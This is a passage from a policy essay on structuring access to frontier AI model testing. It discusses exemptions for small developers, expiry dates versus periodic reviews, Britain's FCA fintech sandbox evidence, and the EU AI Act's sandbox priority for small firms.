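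Congress could guarantee that early access favours no one by setting out in law who may apply to the testing programme and in what order. A draft bill from June, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with state laws, included a voluntary federal testing programme.

### Sparing small developers

Open rules would not help a company that can't afford to follow them. The nuclear regulator deals with this partly by charging developers of newer reactors less per hour. A discount would achieve little in the AI review, which has no reported fee. Subsidising developers' own costs would help more, but taxpayers would be paying companies that may have raised billions from investors.

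The AI proposals mostly exempt small companies instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested reviewing only developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. It would count affiliated companies together so that a developer couldn't avoid review by splitting up. The FRONTIER Act calls a developer "large" if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Developers that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion are "very large" and would also face outside assessments.

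The bill defines large developers by both revenue and spending, which matters for whether they can afford an audit. Suppose the audit costs $5 million a year. A developer that only just counts as large has an average revenue of about $17 million a year, and the audit would take 30% of that. But the developer has also spent an average of at least $333 million a year on AI. The audit would add only 1.5% to that spending, so the developer could probably afford it.

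A laboratory that had spent $3 billion of investors' money but not yet sold anything would be exempt because it would not count as large, however dangerous its model. Exempt developers also get no official assessment to show customers, which some open-weight developers already worry about. Letting exempt companies volunteer for review would give them an assessment to show, but it would also give reviewers more work.

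### Giving the privileges an end date

A temporary arrangement can become permanent if nobody has to renew it. An article that Protect Democracy (2026) quoted in court warned that a process based on White House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance". An expiry date would force officials to defend the arrangement again and say who had benefited from it.

An expiry date can also interrupt useful work because of an unrelated budget fight. Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse for software flaws, relies on legal protections from 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. Those protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since extended them twice, most recently to September 30, 2026. In August the House and Senate passed bills that differed on whether to extend them again. A senior official said the clearinghouse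 would be "fundamentally challenged" without them.

The FRONTIER Act avoids this by requiring reviews instead of setting an expiry date. Officials would have to reconsider the coverage thresholds at least every two years and publish their reasons. This is safer, but officials could keep the thresholds by writing a routine report, which is easier than winning a vote for renewal.

An end date could apply to the head start instead of the whole scheme, so no one would lose access when it came. If officials had 14 days to publish anything they showed to selected companies, they could still get private technical advice on a draft, and the August briefing would have given its audience a lead of at most two weeks.

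### Britain's financial sandbox

Britain's regulatory sandbox offers some evidence on what happens when a regulator opens early testing to applicants under published criteria. The Financial Conduct Authority started it in 2016 to let companies try out new financial products on real customers under supervision. Applicants have to show that their product is a genuine innovation, could benefit consumers, needs testing and is ready for it. The authority received 146 applications for the first two rounds and accepted 50.

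Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche studied how entering a sandbox affects fundraising in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024). The companies admitted might have raised more money anyway because they were better, so comparing them with the rest of the industry would be misleading. The authority admitted companies in rounds, which let Cornelli and colleagues compare those already in with those that would get in later. As a check, they also compared participants with similar companies that never entered.

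Companies raised about 15% more capital after they entered the sandbox, and their chance of raising any rose by half (for example, from 10% to about 15% in a given period). They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The effect on funding was stronger for smaller and younger companies, which investors find harder to judge. Cornelli and colleagues concluded that the sandbox probably helped by giving investors information and by lowering the cost or uncertainty of regulation.

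This is good evidence that being selected helps, but much weaker evidence that the sandbox made the market easier to enter. Suppose 100 start-ups would each raise £1 million without a sandbox. If the regulator admits ten and each of those raises 15% more, they gain £1.5 million in total. If investors have no additional money to spend, the other 90 lose about £17,000 each, and the industry as a whole raises no more than before. Comparing early entrants with later ones cannot rule this out, because it does not measure what happened to everyone else.

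To settle the matter, researchers would need to know whether more companies entered the market overall, and how rejected applicants did compared with those only just accepted. Large banks such as HSBC and Lloyds took part in the first round, so the sandbox was not reserved for newcomers. Still, a regulator that mostly selects young firms at least gives the advantage to companies that need it more. In 2021 the authority also began accepting applications all year, so companies no longer had to wait for the next round.

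### Europe's priority for small firms

The European Union's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI systems. Small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, get priority if they meet the conditions for entry. They normally take part free of charge, although authorities may recover exceptional costs. The entry conditions must be transparent and fair, and an applicant should get a decision within three months.

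A participant can also ask for a report on what it did and learned, and use it to show that its product complies with the act. If it follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it avoids administrative fines for breaking the act, though it remains liable for harm to others. Companies outside the sandbox do not get these valuable privileges. The act partly makes up for this by having authorities publish yearly reports on the results, so that other companies can learn from the tests.

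The 2026 amendment to the act provides for an EU-level sandbox, run by the AI Office, which also gives priority to small firms. It gives member states more time to open their own sandboxes, which were originally due by August 2026. Until enough sandboxes are running, priority does little to help small firms. If a sandbox has room for ten companies and gives every place to a start-up, it excludes all the other start-ups that applied as well as the large firms.

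The national sandboxes fit frontier AI only loosely. They are meant for AI systems such as medical or hiring software, and most companies that make those do not train frontier models. The EU's usual definition of a small or medium-sized company also limits staff and either sales or assets. A laboratory with 100 employees, billions from investors and hardly any sales could meet those limits, and would then have priority over a software company with 300 employees and far less money.
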